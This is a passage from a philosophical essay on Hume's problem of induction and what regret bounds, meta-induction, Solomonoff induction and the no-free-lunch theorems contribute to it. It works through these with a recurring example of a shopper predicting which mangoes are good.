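With sixteen equally weighted methods, each w(i) is 1/16, so the regret relative to any of them, including whichever turns out to be best, is at most 4 bits. This bound holds for any sequence of any length. Over 1,000 days, the regret averages at most 0.004 bits a day.

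The table shows the case where one of the sixteen is a clairvoyant who is always certain and always right, and the other fifteen say 1/2 every day.

| Day | Mixture's probability for that day's outcome | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Total loss of each of the fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 3.45 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.98 | 10 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 | 4.00 | 20 |

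The clairvoyant loses nothing, so the last row is close to the worst case. The shopper did not need to know that any of the sixteen was clairvoyant, let alone which one.

If she instead gave half the weight to a favourite method and divided the rest equally among the other fifteen, her regret against the favourite would be at most 1 bit, but the limit for the others would rise to 4.9 bits. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the best single guarantee against all the methods.

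The updating rule is the same as conditionalisation, with methods in place of hypotheses, but we can prove different things about it. The limit of 4 bits holds even if the shopper believes in none of her methods and all of them are wrong. It also holds without the i.i.d. assumption, which the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation requires. The limit would still hold if the stall changed supplier every week or an enemy chose the mangoes.

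### Schurz's two steps

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases his answer to Hume on results of this kind. He calls ordinary induction about events *object-induction*, and induction about the success of methods *meta-induction*. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) presents the answer in two steps. The first is a mathematical argument that meta-induction is optimal among all the methods accessible to a person. The second is an empirical argument that object-induction has so far been more successful than its non-inductive rivals, so meta-induction now supports using it. Schurz claims that this is no longer circular, because the inference from past success to future reliance uses meta-induction, which the first step justified without appealing to experience.

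In his version, each method earns a score between 0 and 1 every day, and its success rate is its average score. After n days, a method among m has a weight proportional to exp(η × its total score), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)). For a broad class of scoring rules, which does not include log loss, the guarantee is

best success rate among the methods − success rate of meta-induction ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n).

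| Days | Limit with 16 methods | Limit with 1,000 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

After thirty mangoes, the limit is too loose to be much use. If the best of sixteen methods had a success rate of 0.9, meta-induction's rate could still be as low as 0.36, which is worse than predicting 1/2 every day. The limit becomes informative after a few years of daily mangoes.

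Schurz escapes the objections to Reichenbach by restricting his claim to accessible methods, those whose predictions and record the person can find out. A shopper who uses meta-induction will come to follow a clairvoyant at the market. If nobody has heard of the clairvoyant, the shopper could not have followed her anyway, so falling short of her is no fault. The restriction also avoids Putnam's diagonal argument, since Schurz does not claim to match every possible method. The set of methods may grow over time, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially.

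Schurz recommends applying meta-induction on top of whatever methods one has, while trying to find better ones. He does not recommend it on its own, because a person with only bad methods to combine will predict badly.

Schurz accepts that meta-induction could also have favoured prophecy, since nothing rules this out in advance. In a journal issue on his work, Pitts argued that some religious believers have in effect reasoned meta-inductively by trusting a prophet whose earlier predictions came true. Schurz agrees that several biblical stories have this form, but he rejects prophecy because of its record, since he knows of no miracle report that several independent observers confirmed. The second step therefore relies heavily on the historical record and on our ability to tell what happened.

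### From the record to ordinary induction

Even if we accept the first step, several gaps remain between "object-induction has the best record" and "we should rely on object-induction". Sterkenburg points out that having the largest weight is not enough. Suppose science has a weight of 0.4 and sixty kinds of fortune-telling have 0.01 each. If all sixty predict a bad mango and science predicts a good one, the mixture leans towards "bad". Schurz therefore needs the stronger premise that science has done so much better than every other method that its predictions nearly match the mixture's. Sterkenburg thinks this premise is perhaps too strong.

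Sterkenburg also argues that the conclusion holds only for now. Object-induction is not itself optimal, and if it began to fail, meta-induction would start to favour something else. So at best we are justified in following science's current predictions, but not in adopting a policy of always following science. He still considers this an important result, because people want to know whether to rely on science today.

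Henderson does not think the optimality argument justifies even today's prediction. As she reconstructs it, the argument needs the premise that if one method is justified in a situation, and another gives nearly the same prediction there, then applying the second is justified too. But suppose a careful scientist and someone tossing a coin both predict rain. The coin-tosser agrees with the scientist only by luck, so their agreement does not justify the coin-tosser's prediction.

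Justification might still pass from one method to another if they agree for a good reason, for instance because one approximates the other. Henderson replies that object-induction's success doesn't depend on meta-induction, as this argument would need it to. Meta-induction does well because it can draw on successful methods such as object-induction, whereas object-induction does well, if it does, because of how the world is structured. We could try to support the premise by pointing out that such approximations have worked in science before, but that would be another induction.

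Schurz answered in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023). He agrees the premise is implausible but says his argument needs only a much weaker condition on approximation.

I think Henderson's example counts against calling object-induction a justified *method*, but matters less for the shopper. If meta-induction is justified, she can adopt its prediction. If the mixture gives "good" a probability of 0.88 and science gives it 0.9, she can use 0.88 without transferring any justification to science. Similarly, someone who knows that the coin agrees with the scientist has a reason to expect rain, although the coin is not that reason.

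A more serious problem for the second step is which methods to include. Shogenji, another contributor to the journal issue, pointed out that a method that has predicted exactly as science has up to now, but will predict the opposite from tomorrow, has as good a record as science. If the shopper includes both with equal weights, and science gives "good" a probability of 0.9 tomorrow, the other method gives it 0.1 and the mixture gives it 0.5. She then learns nothing about the next mango from her previous thirty.

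Schurz replies that his claim about past success concerns methods people have actually used, such as astrology and divination, and nobody has used a method like this one. He also cites a theorem about methods that switch between a few basic ones. If the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days, a person can do as well in the long run as all the switching methods by tracking only the records of the basic ones.

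The theorem is useful because she does not have to list every strange method to guard against it. But it concerns the long run, and tomorrow's prediction still depends on whether the reversing method is on the list. Nobody has used that method, but the proof of optimality applies just as well to a list that includes it. Sterkenburg also leaves the choice of methods as an open challenge to Schurz, arguing that the relevant kind of optimality would have to survive the addition of new methods.

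### Equal averages and unequal risks

The first step seems to conflict with Wolpert's theorem that all algorithms do equally well on a uniform average. Wolpert agrees that the regret guarantees are correct and explains them as a "free lunch" that comes from correlations between the errors of different methods. His theorem compares methods by their averages, but two methods with the same average can still differ in how much each can lose to the other in a single history. He calls this second kind of comparison head-to-head.

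The three-day example illustrates this. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on "always good" and "always bad", and halves a method's weight each time that method makes a mistake. The table gives total errors, where the mixture's error on each day is the probability it gave to the outcome that did not happen.

| History | Mixture | Always good | Always bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 1.03 | 0 | 3 |
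| good, good, bad | 1.63 | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad, good | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad, bad | 1.67 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good, good | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
| bad, good, bad | 1.67 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, bad, good | 1.63 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, bad, bad | 1.03 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.50** | **1.50** | **1.50** |

The mixture does at most 1.03 worse than "always good", but it can do 1.97 better. It does worse by smaller amounts in several other histories, so the averages are equal.

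Wolpert doubts that such a comparison is a reason to prefer the mixture. Under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, it is not a reason, because a Bayesian chooses whatever has the lowest expected error according to her own probabilities. Someone who thinks the eight histories equally likely expects an error of 1.5 from each of the three methods and has no reason to care how the methods' errors compare in each history. Wolpert adds that the guarantees mean little for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every new result.

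Schurz replies that the equal averages depend on a uniform prior over histories, whereas meta-induction needs no particular prior. Someone unsure which prior to adopt can put several into the mixture as rival methods. He answers the comparison with practice by noting that scientists do combine results in meta-analyses, and that patients weigh the opinions of doctors who disagree.

Both are partly right. The limit on regret holds under any prior, and it would matter to a shopper who has no prior and does not want to fall far behind her advisers. But wanting to avoid regret is a preference about outcomes, and the limit does not make any of the eight histories more likely than another.

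### Mixing every computable predictor

If the choice of methods causes trouble, one might try to include them all. Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to this in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* is a weighted mixture of every predictor that a computer program could carry out. In the best-known version, a predictor's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. Although there are infinitely many programs, the weights add up to no more than 1.

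The proof of the regret limit also works for infinitely many methods. A predictor with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100 bits more than that predictor on any sequence. Over a million days, this is 0.0001 bits a day. Over thirty days, the limit is no help, because a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 every day loses only 30 bits.

The mixture is also guaranteed to be reliable under one condition. If a computable probability distribution generates the mangoes, the mixture's probabilities converge on the true ones with probability one. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call the method a "witness to the possibility of general learning", since it assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which. This assumption is much weaker than a model of mangoes,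 but it is still an assumption about the world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

Optimality looks more promising than reliability at this point, because statisticians *are* restricted to methods they can compute. Solomonoff induction is competitive with all of those methods, whatever nature does. But it is not computable itself. If it were, Putnam's diagonal construction would produce a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, and it provably learns to predict every computable sequence. We compared it only with computable methods because those are the ones we can use, and the same restriction rules out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg takes this to defeat the claim to universal optimality.

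The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin partly solved the problem by enlarging the class to include programs that may at some point stop producing output. The mixture of this larger class belongs to the class itself, and a computer can approximate the probabilities it gives to whole sequences, using estimates that rise toward the true values. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio may move up or down as the estimates improve. A computer can therefore produce estimates that eventually approach the right prediction, but we can never be sure that the current estimate is close. The shopper has to predict before she eats, so she must stop the computation at some point. If she uses a computable rule for stopping, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies again.

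The weights also depend on the language we write the programs in. An interpreter lets a program in one language run in another, so its length changes by at most a fixed number of bits. This change can matter a great deal for a particular prediction, though advocates often treat it as harmless because a fixed number matters less and less as the data grow. Suppose that in one language "always good" takes 5 bits and "good for thirty days, then bad" takes 15. After thirty good mangoes, both programs fit the data, and the first outweighs the second by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The same guarantees hold for another language in which the lengths are reversed, but there the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next mango is bad.

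Some advocates reply that the predictions from different languages eventually converge, and that real computers can approximate the ideal. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that they cannot rely on both replies at once, because the computable approximations need not converge with one another. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for *some* choice of language. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone defends a particular language, and he thinks such a defence would look very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

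### Optimal from where one stands

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland try to say which language to use. They accept that simplicity means little until we fix a language, since any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. Drawing on Schurz, they propose favouring *accessible* methods. They measure how accessible a piece of information is to a given person or machine by the length of the shortest description that would let that person or machine retrieve it.

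Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. One can specify it by writing it out in full, by giving a compressed file to someone who can unpack it, or by typing a short command on a computer with an internet connection. For someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The *information vantage point* of a person or machine is all the information they can draw on. Formally, it is a universal computer together with an unlimited store of background data, q, which its programs can consult. Solomonoff induction from this vantage point gives high weight to predictors that are short to describe with the help of q.

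Their main result, Theorem 3, limits the regret of this method against any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. Write

- L(p, x) for the rival's total log loss on x;
- K(x | q) for the loss of Solomonoff induction on x with background data q;
- I(p : x | q) = K(x | q) − K(x | p, q) for the number of bits by which adding p to the background data would reduce that loss.

The last quantity measures how much p reveals about x that q does not. The theorem is that, up to a constant that does not depend on p, q or x,

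K(x | q) − L(p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p) ≤ I(p : x | q).

The proof is similar to the earlier one:

1. If the background data were p, one of the programs in the mixture would be an interpreter that runs the rival. Its weight does not depend on p, so K(x | p) is at most L(p, x) plus a constant.
2. The regret is therefore at most K(x | q) − K(x | p), plus the constant.
3. Subtracting K(x | p, q) from both terms turns this difference into I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p).
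4. Extra background data never increase the loss by more than a constant, so I(q : x | p) is not significantly below zero, and dropping it gives the second inequality.

This improves on a limit that depends only on the length of the rival's code. Suppose a rival's program contains a million random digits. The older limit on regret would be about a million bits, while the new one is close to zero because the digits reveal nothing about the mangoes. If the program instead contains a list of how the next thirty mangoes will taste, it could beat the shopper by about 30 bits, which the theorem allows.

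Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a small program cannot create such information from nothing, even with random numbers. They conclude that although we cannot be sure the method will predict accurately, no realistic alternative is substantially better.

The theorem specifies what a better predictor would need to have, but it does not help the shopper recognise one. Suppose a superstitious friend has always said that the stall's mangoes will turn bad on the thirty-first day. In the formal sense, his rule contains information about the data if they do turn bad that day, and not otherwise. On the thirtieth day she cannot tell which is the case, and the theorem holds either way.

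The vantage point also makes the choice of language less arbitrary than in Solomonoff's version, because it reflects the information a person has. But people have different information, some of which may be false or misleading. The theorem holds for every q, so two people with different background data can make opposite predictions from the same thirty mangoes, and both predictions can be optimal. This is close to Levi's view that inquirers start from what they already accept, and neither view includes a justification for the starting point. The method is also still impossible to compute. Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power, and leave the trade-off between computing time and accuracy for other work.

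### A reason to use a method or to believe its conclusions

Philosophers often call Reichenbach's argument a *pragmatic* justification, which suggests that it supports acting on induction but not believing what it predicts. Sterkenburg thinks the label is misleading because an optimality proof concerns accurate prediction, which is an epistemic aim. The proof offers "guaranteed success whenever success can be achieved at all". He is right that relying on such a proof differs from, say, believing something because it is comforting. But a method can serve an epistemic aim without giving us a reason to believe any particular prediction.

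A method can have low regret and still predict badly. Suppose the shopper mixes two methods with equal weights. For thirty days the first gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever happens, and the second gives it 0.1. Then the supplier changes, and their performances are reversed for the next thirty days. By day thirty the mixture has almost all its weight on the first method, so it predicts badly from day thirty-one for nearly a month. After sixty days it has lost 104 bits, whereas saying 1/2 every day would have lost 60. Yet its regret has never been more than 1 bit, because regret is measured against the two methods, and by the end each of them has also lost 104 bits.

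Adding a third method that always assigns probability 1/2 would have limited the mixture's total loss after sixty days to at most about 62 bits, although the mixture would still have predicted badly for about eleven days after the change because of the old record. So the shopper has good reason to include cautious methods, and to use the mixture if she has nothing better. But her record on day thirty is the same whether or not the supplier is about to change. The guarantee holds in both cases, so it cannot be a reason to expect one rather than the other.

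A limit on total regret also puts little constraint on any single prediction. Suppose that on day thirty-one the mixture gives "good" a probability of 0.9, and she says 0.1 instead. At worst this adds 3.2 bits to her total loss. With sixteen methods, her regret would then be at most 7.2 bits instead of 4, on any sequence of any length. Sterkenburg answers a similar worry by recommending the strategy with the smallest possible worst-case regret, which picks out a definite prediction. That gives her a reason to choose 0.9 over 0.1 if she aims to keep the worst case as small as possible, but it gives her no evidence about whether the mango will be good.

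Optimality therefore gives a reason to use a method, but does not by itself give a reason to believe its conclusions. Similarly, "if there is any remedy, it is an operation" gives Reichenbach's patient a reason to have the operation but not to expect to recover. Schurz's first step justifies a policy with very few assumptions, mainly that the records are accurate and that the list of methods and the scoring rule are suitable. It does not globally justify the prediction that the next mango will be good.

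It does reduce what she would have to assume to believe that prediction. To rely on empirical risk minimisation, she needed a model containing a good classifier and a supply that never changed. With a mixture, she needs only to assume that some method on her list will go on predicting well, and she need not know which. The regret limit also applies from any later day, using that day's weights. If a method that now has a weight of 0.9 does well over the next hundred mangoes, the mixture will lose at most about 0.15 bits more than that method. The proof of optimality does not show whether any of her methods will do well on those mangoes, which nobody has tasted yet.

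## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems add to Hume's argument

Hume's argument already implied that no proof could show whether any of the shopper's methods will do well on mangoes nobody has tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch theorems leave Hume's problem as it was, although the theorems may seem to leave her worse off than Hume did. They quote Schurz, who called the theorems "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism".

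### What the theorems prove without experience

The first horn of Hume's dilemma concerns what we can prove by reasoning alone, and the second concerns what we can support from experience. The theorems are pure mathematics, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald match them with the first horn. Hume said that nature could change without contradiction. The theorems similarly show that any data-only algorithm could do badly without contradiction, by describing a possible situation in which it does.

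The no-free-lunch theorems match Hume's argument closely, even in the details. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Hume's remark that, however often we have seen two things go together, "we have no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond those" we have experienced. Wolpert's off-training-set risk leaves out every kind of case in the training data, so it measures success only on those further objects.

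Wolpert's own theorem fits the first horn less neatly than the versions that need no average, because it gives every learning situation equal weight, which logic does not require. In 1992 he drew a conclusion that does fit. He argued that reasoning alone cannot tell anyone how to generalise, because a universe in which all labellings are equally probable "cannot be ruled out on an a priori basis". By 1996 he was making the stronger claim that there *are* no a priori distinctions between algorithms, rather than only that we cannot rule out their being equally good.

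Neither statement is enough to establish scepticism. Most people would agree that nobody can prove the next loaf of bread will nourish them, but would still think a lifetime of eating bread is a good reason to expect it. Schaffer concluded that methods for generalising to unseen cases "cannot be justified rigorously", but experience might still justify them in some other way. To rule that out, a sceptic needs the second horn of Hume's dilemma.

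### Whether a record of success helps

Some later results seem to cover the second horn as well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, which look for the best option among many, such as the shortest route between cities. Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's. One rule predicts that Smith's will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones's will start to win. Both rules are learning algorithms that use the professors' past results as data, so the theorem applies to them and they do equally well on a uniform average. This is true even if Jones's algorithms have always searched at random.

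*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves a general result of this kind, which it calls "Meta-No Free Lunch". Suppose the shopper plans to visit ten stalls, each with its own labelling of the eight kinds of mango, and has learned the complete labelling at nine of them. What she has learned rules out none of the 256 possible labellings at the tenth. If colour made no difference at the first nine stalls and she infers that it makes none at the tenth, she is assuming that stalls resemble one another.

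Perhaps evolution gave us our inductive biases, so that nobody has to learn them, but selection can only strengthen a bias that the first generation already had. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Each creature is born with a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs, and there are 19 possible responses. Each day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those with the right response survive. After three days with three different inputs, all the survivors have the right response to those three. But if the first generation contained every possible set of responses in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than guessing.

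These results show that no record of past success *entails* anything about the next problem. This is still a claim about what we can deduce, with past successes added to the premises. Hume's second horn also relies on the rule that an argument may not presuppose its own conclusion, and counting labellings does not support that rule. A philosopher who thinks that some circular arguments justify their conclusions could accept every theorem and still reject the second horn.

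The results do show that choosing a bias by its track record is itself a learning problem that also needs a bias. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about statistics. Analysts must decide what to measure and which possibilities to consider before they can infer anything, and a formal procedure for making those decisions involves further decisions of the same sort. The paper traces this "meta-level no-free-lunch" to Hume.

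### What a uniform average takes for granted

The main support for the radical reading is Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent on average. An algorithm's expected error is its average error across situations, weighted by how probable each situation is. Wolpert points out that the probabilities describe only the world and the errors describe only how the algorithm performs in each situation. An algorithm does well if its errors are low in the probable situations. The averages in Wolpert's claim give every situation the same probability, so whether their equality matters to anyone choosing an algorithm depends on what reason we have to assign probabilities that way.

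Rao, Gordon and Spears replied that equal probabilities are "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". They showed that Schaffer's version of the theorem is trivial. An unseen mango is either good or bad, so if we average over both possibilities, any guess about it is wrong half the time. An algorithm's failure to learn in a uniformly random universe is therefore not a flaw in the algorithm.

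Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this point to the mathematician George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past experience "does not in this case affect future experience". In 1950 Carnap objected that an inductive logic that gives equal probability to every complete description of the world amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". The shopper who thought every history of the stall equally likely was following this principle, so after thirty good mangoes she still thought the probability that the next would be good was 1/2.

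Schurz adds that such a person holds very strong opinions about the world. If the stall sells mangoes for ever and she treats every history alike, she must be certain of two things:

- **The share of good mangoes will tend to one half.** Treating all histories alike means treating each mango as the toss of a fair coin. Over just 1,000 mangoes, the probability that between 45% and 55% are good is already more than 99.8%.
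- **No computer program could generate the sequence.** Any particular endless sequence begins with some particular run of n results, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the whole sequence has probability zero. There are only countably many programs, so all the sequences they can generate have a total probability of zero too.

Schurz concludes that people who adopt this distribution are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". The terminology is confusing because a *uniform* distribution over histories gives almost no probability to the *uniformity* of nature that Hume had in mind.

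Defenders of the theorems sometimes answer, correctly, that equal probabilities are not strictly necessary, but the alternatives are also very special. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which all search algorithms perform equally. Suppose the shopper wants to find a good kind of mango in as few tastings as possible, and she knows that exactly one of the eight kinds is good, with each equally likely to be the one. Every search order then takes 4.5 tastings on average, although she has excluded 248 of the 256 labellings.

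If the labellings in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. For the mangoes, this means that if the set contains one labelling, it contains every other labelling with the same number of good kinds. Only 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ sets of labellings have this property. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to have it.

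Prediction requires a different symmetry. If exactly one kind is good and the first one she tastes is bad, each of the other seven is bad with probability 6/7, so predicting "bad" is more likely to be correct than predicting "good".

### Where the burden of proof lies

Wolpert replies that as many priors favour one algorithm as favour another, so a uniform distribution is "the average case" rather than a strange special case. He concludes that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior suits it.

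Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject both parts of this reply. An average over priors is open to the same objection as an average over situations, and they think Wolpert's critics accepted the burden too readily. Rao and his co-authors conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which further work in physics might measure. Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005) proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", that the process presenting us with learning problems is not uniform. Wolpert can agree with both and still ask for a formal justification. The weak assumption also wouldn't favour cross-validation, since it holds even in a world where anti-cross-validation does better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own distribution, which he has not done.

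Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what the probability of a learning situation means. If it is someone's degree of belief, we need a reason to hold that belief, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance makes a uniform distribution the objectively correct one. Wolpert seems to have physical chances in mind, because he suggests that someone who knew enough physics and psychology could calculate the distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that such chances exist, let alone that they are all equal.

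Wolpert has a good reason for wanting *some* prior, though not for wanting a uniform one in particular. The guarantees of learning theory hold the situation fixed and average over the data that might turn up, whereas the shopper knows her data but not her situation. Suppose a stall has either no bad mangoes or 10% bad ones. If 10% are bad, the chance of thirty good ones in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the chance that she is at a stall with bad mangoes, given that she has had thirty good ones, also depends on the prior, which is how common such stalls are. If 99 stalls in 100 have 10% bad mangoes, that chance is about 81%.

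In his reply to Schurz, Wolpert denies that he gives the uniform distribution any special status. He calls the theorems "a mathematical tool" and says it is a category error to read assumptions about the world into them. This is a good defence of a modest conclusion, and the proof of the textbook theorem uses an average in the same way. But if the weights are only a device, we cannot infer from the equal averages what to expect from an algorithm.

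So the burden of proof depends on what someone claims. The theorems show that no one can prove, without assumptions, that cross-validation will do better than its opposite on unseen cases. But someone who says that we should expect it to do *no* better is also making a claim about unseen cases, and needs to give a reason for it.

In the same reply, Wolpert seems to offer such a reason. Statistical physics treats all arrangements of a system's parts that have the same energy as equally probable, and he says that thousands of experiments support this assumption. He uses this against Schurz, who prefers to treat every *proportion* of outcomes as equally likely, as the shopper who reached 31/32 did. The experiments are good evidence about magnets and gases, but they can't support a uniform distribution over learning situations in general. If physicists had thought every sequence of experimental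 results equally likely, thousands of successes would have given them no reason to expect another.

### What the theorems establish beyond Hume

The theorems that don't use averages still go beyond Hume in some respects. For example, they cover every fixed rule from data to predictions. Hume wrote about expecting the future to resemble the past, and philosophers have struggled ever since to say what counts as resemblance, and so what counts as induction. This difficulty doesn't affect the theorems, which apply equally to "same as yesterday", its opposite and "always good". A defender of induction therefore cannot avoid their conclusions by describing inductive method more carefully, if the result is still a rule that takes only data.

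The theorems also define success exactly. The textbook theorem, for example, concerns an expected risk of at least 1/4, and Belot's theorems use several different standards. The choice of standard can change the result. Wolpert acknowledges that his equivalence fails for some ways of scoring errors, and squared error is one of them. Suppose we score a forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave to "good" and the outcome, counting good as 1 and bad as 0. If good and bad are equally likely, a forecaster who is always certain has an average error of 1/2, while one who always says 1/2 has an error of 1/4. The second forecaster does better even on Wolpert's uniform average, but she has learned nothing from the data, so her advantage does little to justify induction.

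The theorems' third addition to Hume's argument is that no data-only algorithm succeeds wherever any of its rivals would, because for each one there are situations in which it fails and another algorithm does perfectly. Hume's imagined change in nature naturally suggests instead that everyone would fail together. Reichenbach relied on a similar thought when he argued that induction works if anything does. Schurz keeps a version of Reichenbach's claim only by limiting which rivals count.

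I think the most important addition is that the theorems about classification hold even if nature never changes. The shopper can assume that mangoes of the same kind always taste alike, that the stall never changes supplier, and that each mango is an independent draw from the same supply. A Humean sceptic would not grant this uniformity principle. Yet even with it, every data-only algorithm does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Even if someone refuted Hume's doubts about whether the future resembles the past, the shopper would not know whether the green mango resembles her good ones or her bad ones. Goodman had already made this point about patterns, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* notes, and the theorems make it precise for algorithms.

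### Whether this deepens the scepticism

On the radical reading, Hume showed that we have no reason to trust induction, and the theorems show that we should expect it to do no better than tossing a coin. The second claim is of a different type, although it sounds more sceptical. Suppose the shopper asks how often she will be right about kinds she has never tasted. Hume's sceptic says she has no reason to expect any particular rate of success, whereas someone who relies on the uniform average tells her to expect to be right half the time.

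The uniform distribution expresses an opinion about mangoes that nobody has tasted, so Hume's dilemma applies to it. We cannot prove it, because other distributions are possible without contradiction. We cannot support it from experience either, because anyone who accepts it has to treat experience as irrelevant to unseen cases. Hume's argument therefore counts against the uniform distribution as much as against the uniformity of nature.

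It helps to separate the claims that people have drawn from the theorems.

| Claim | What it needs besides the mathematics | Did Hume argue for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every data-only algorithm fails in some situation where another succeeds | Nothing, for standard learning problems | No |
| Nobody can prove, without assumptions, that cross-validation will beat its opposite on unseen cases | Nothing | Yes, about induction in general |
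| We should expect cross-validation to do no better than its opposite on unseen cases | A uniform distribution, or one with a similar symmetry | No, and his argument counts against it |
| We have no reason of any kind to prefer cross-validation | Hume's second horn | Yes, about induction in general |

Only the last two claims would trouble someone who already accepts that induction is fallible and unprovable. The third depends on a premise that a sceptic is not entitled to, and the fourth depends on Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore seem right that the theorems do not deepen Humean scepticism. A shopper who could answer Hume, by justifying her model and the assumption that the supply stays the same, would have no further reason to worry about the theorems. With enough data, the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation would supply the rest of the justification she needs.

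The theorems still do more than restate Hume. His argument for the first horn shows that no prediction is certain, but it took mathematics to find out which weaker guarantees we can have without experience. Hume's argument gives no hint of the regret limits, which hold in every conceivable history, including those in which nature changes. Nor does it show that no method can be guaranteed to do well wherever some rival does.

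## How the regress of justifying assumptions could end

Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect the regress of justifying assumptions to lead quickly out of machine learning and into the ordinary problem of induction. We can test this by tracing one of the shopper's predictions back through the assumptions behind it.

### From one mango back to Hume

The shopper ran empirical risk minimisation on thirty mangoes, with a model that ignores colour, and predicts that the green, soft, fragrant mango is good. Suppose her friend accepts her memory of the thirty mangoes but asks her to justify everything else she used to make the prediction.

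| His question | Her answer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Why ignore colour? | The stall sells Keitts, which can stay green when ripe | The stall's label, and what growers have seen of other Keitts |
| Why record skin, feel and smell, but not weight or the day of the week? | People check those things when they choose fruit | Other people's success with other fruit |
| Why assume that the supply never changes? | The stall has had one supplier all year | The stallholder's word, and her experience that such arrangements last |
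| Why trust the stallholder? | He has never misled her | His past honesty |

Each answer is a further induction, and no learning algorithm produced any of them.

She could try to use an algorithm for the first one. To choose between ignoring colour and ignoring feel, she might run cross-validation on the six kinds she has tasted, holding back one at a time. Both models get the four kinds with no smell right, because for each of these, another kind in the data matches it on the two features the model uses. Neither model has such a match for the yellow, soft, fragrant kind or the green, firm, fragrant kind, so the models tie unless one is luckier on those two.

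A larger record could break the tie. If she had two hundred mangoes from another stall, covering all eight kinds, cross-validation might clearly favour ignoring colour. Machine learning would then support her model, but she would be assuming that the two stalls sell similar fruit. Her friend could also ask why she compared only these two models, and she would again answer with facts about Keitts. Growers propagate the variety by grafting, so the trees are genetic copies, and trees with the same genes have so far borne similar fruit. The evidence for this comes from trees that people have already observed.

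Trying to justify the i.i.d. assumption leads to Hume's problem in even fewer steps. She can check whether the share of good mangoes was about the same in the first fifteen as in the last fifteen. If it was, she has some evidence that the supply had not changed by day thirty. To conclude anything about day thirty-one, she has to assume that a supply that has been steady will stay steady.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore seem right about the shopper. Other users could stay within machine learning for longer. A company might use one algorithm to pick features, another to pick a model and a third to watch for changes in the data. But each algorithm needs a bias too, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that turning a real problem into a formal one, with a fixed set of cases and labels, is itself a modelling choice. Somebody has to make the first such choice without having learned it from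 an algorithm. The shopper ends up with various claims about fruit, growers and traders, and Hume's question applies to each.

Someone asked to justify an assumption could go on giving reasons forever, stop at something that needs no further reason, or return to something she has already said. She could also deny that she needs to give reasons at all.

### A chain without an end

Sober's view of evidence leads to an endless chain, since each background theory needs support from another. Okasha found this less troubling than a single vast assumption that nobody could test, but that comparison leaves open whether an endless chain could justify anything.

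It is tempting to say no, because support that always comes from further back never seems to arrive. A calculation suggests some caution. Suppose the prediction depends on one assumption, that assumption on another, and so on for ever. Suppose also that each claim has a probability of 0.99 if the next one back is true, and 0.04 if it is false. If q is the probability of the next claim back, the probability of the claim itself is

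p = 0.99q + 0.04(1 − q) = 0.04 + 0.95q.

The shopper can pick any probability for the hundredth assumption and work forwards to the prediction. The effect of her choice is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, so less than 1% of it is left at the end, and the prediction's probability is about 0.80 whatever she picked. In this sense, an endless chain of assumptions can determine a probability without a starting point.

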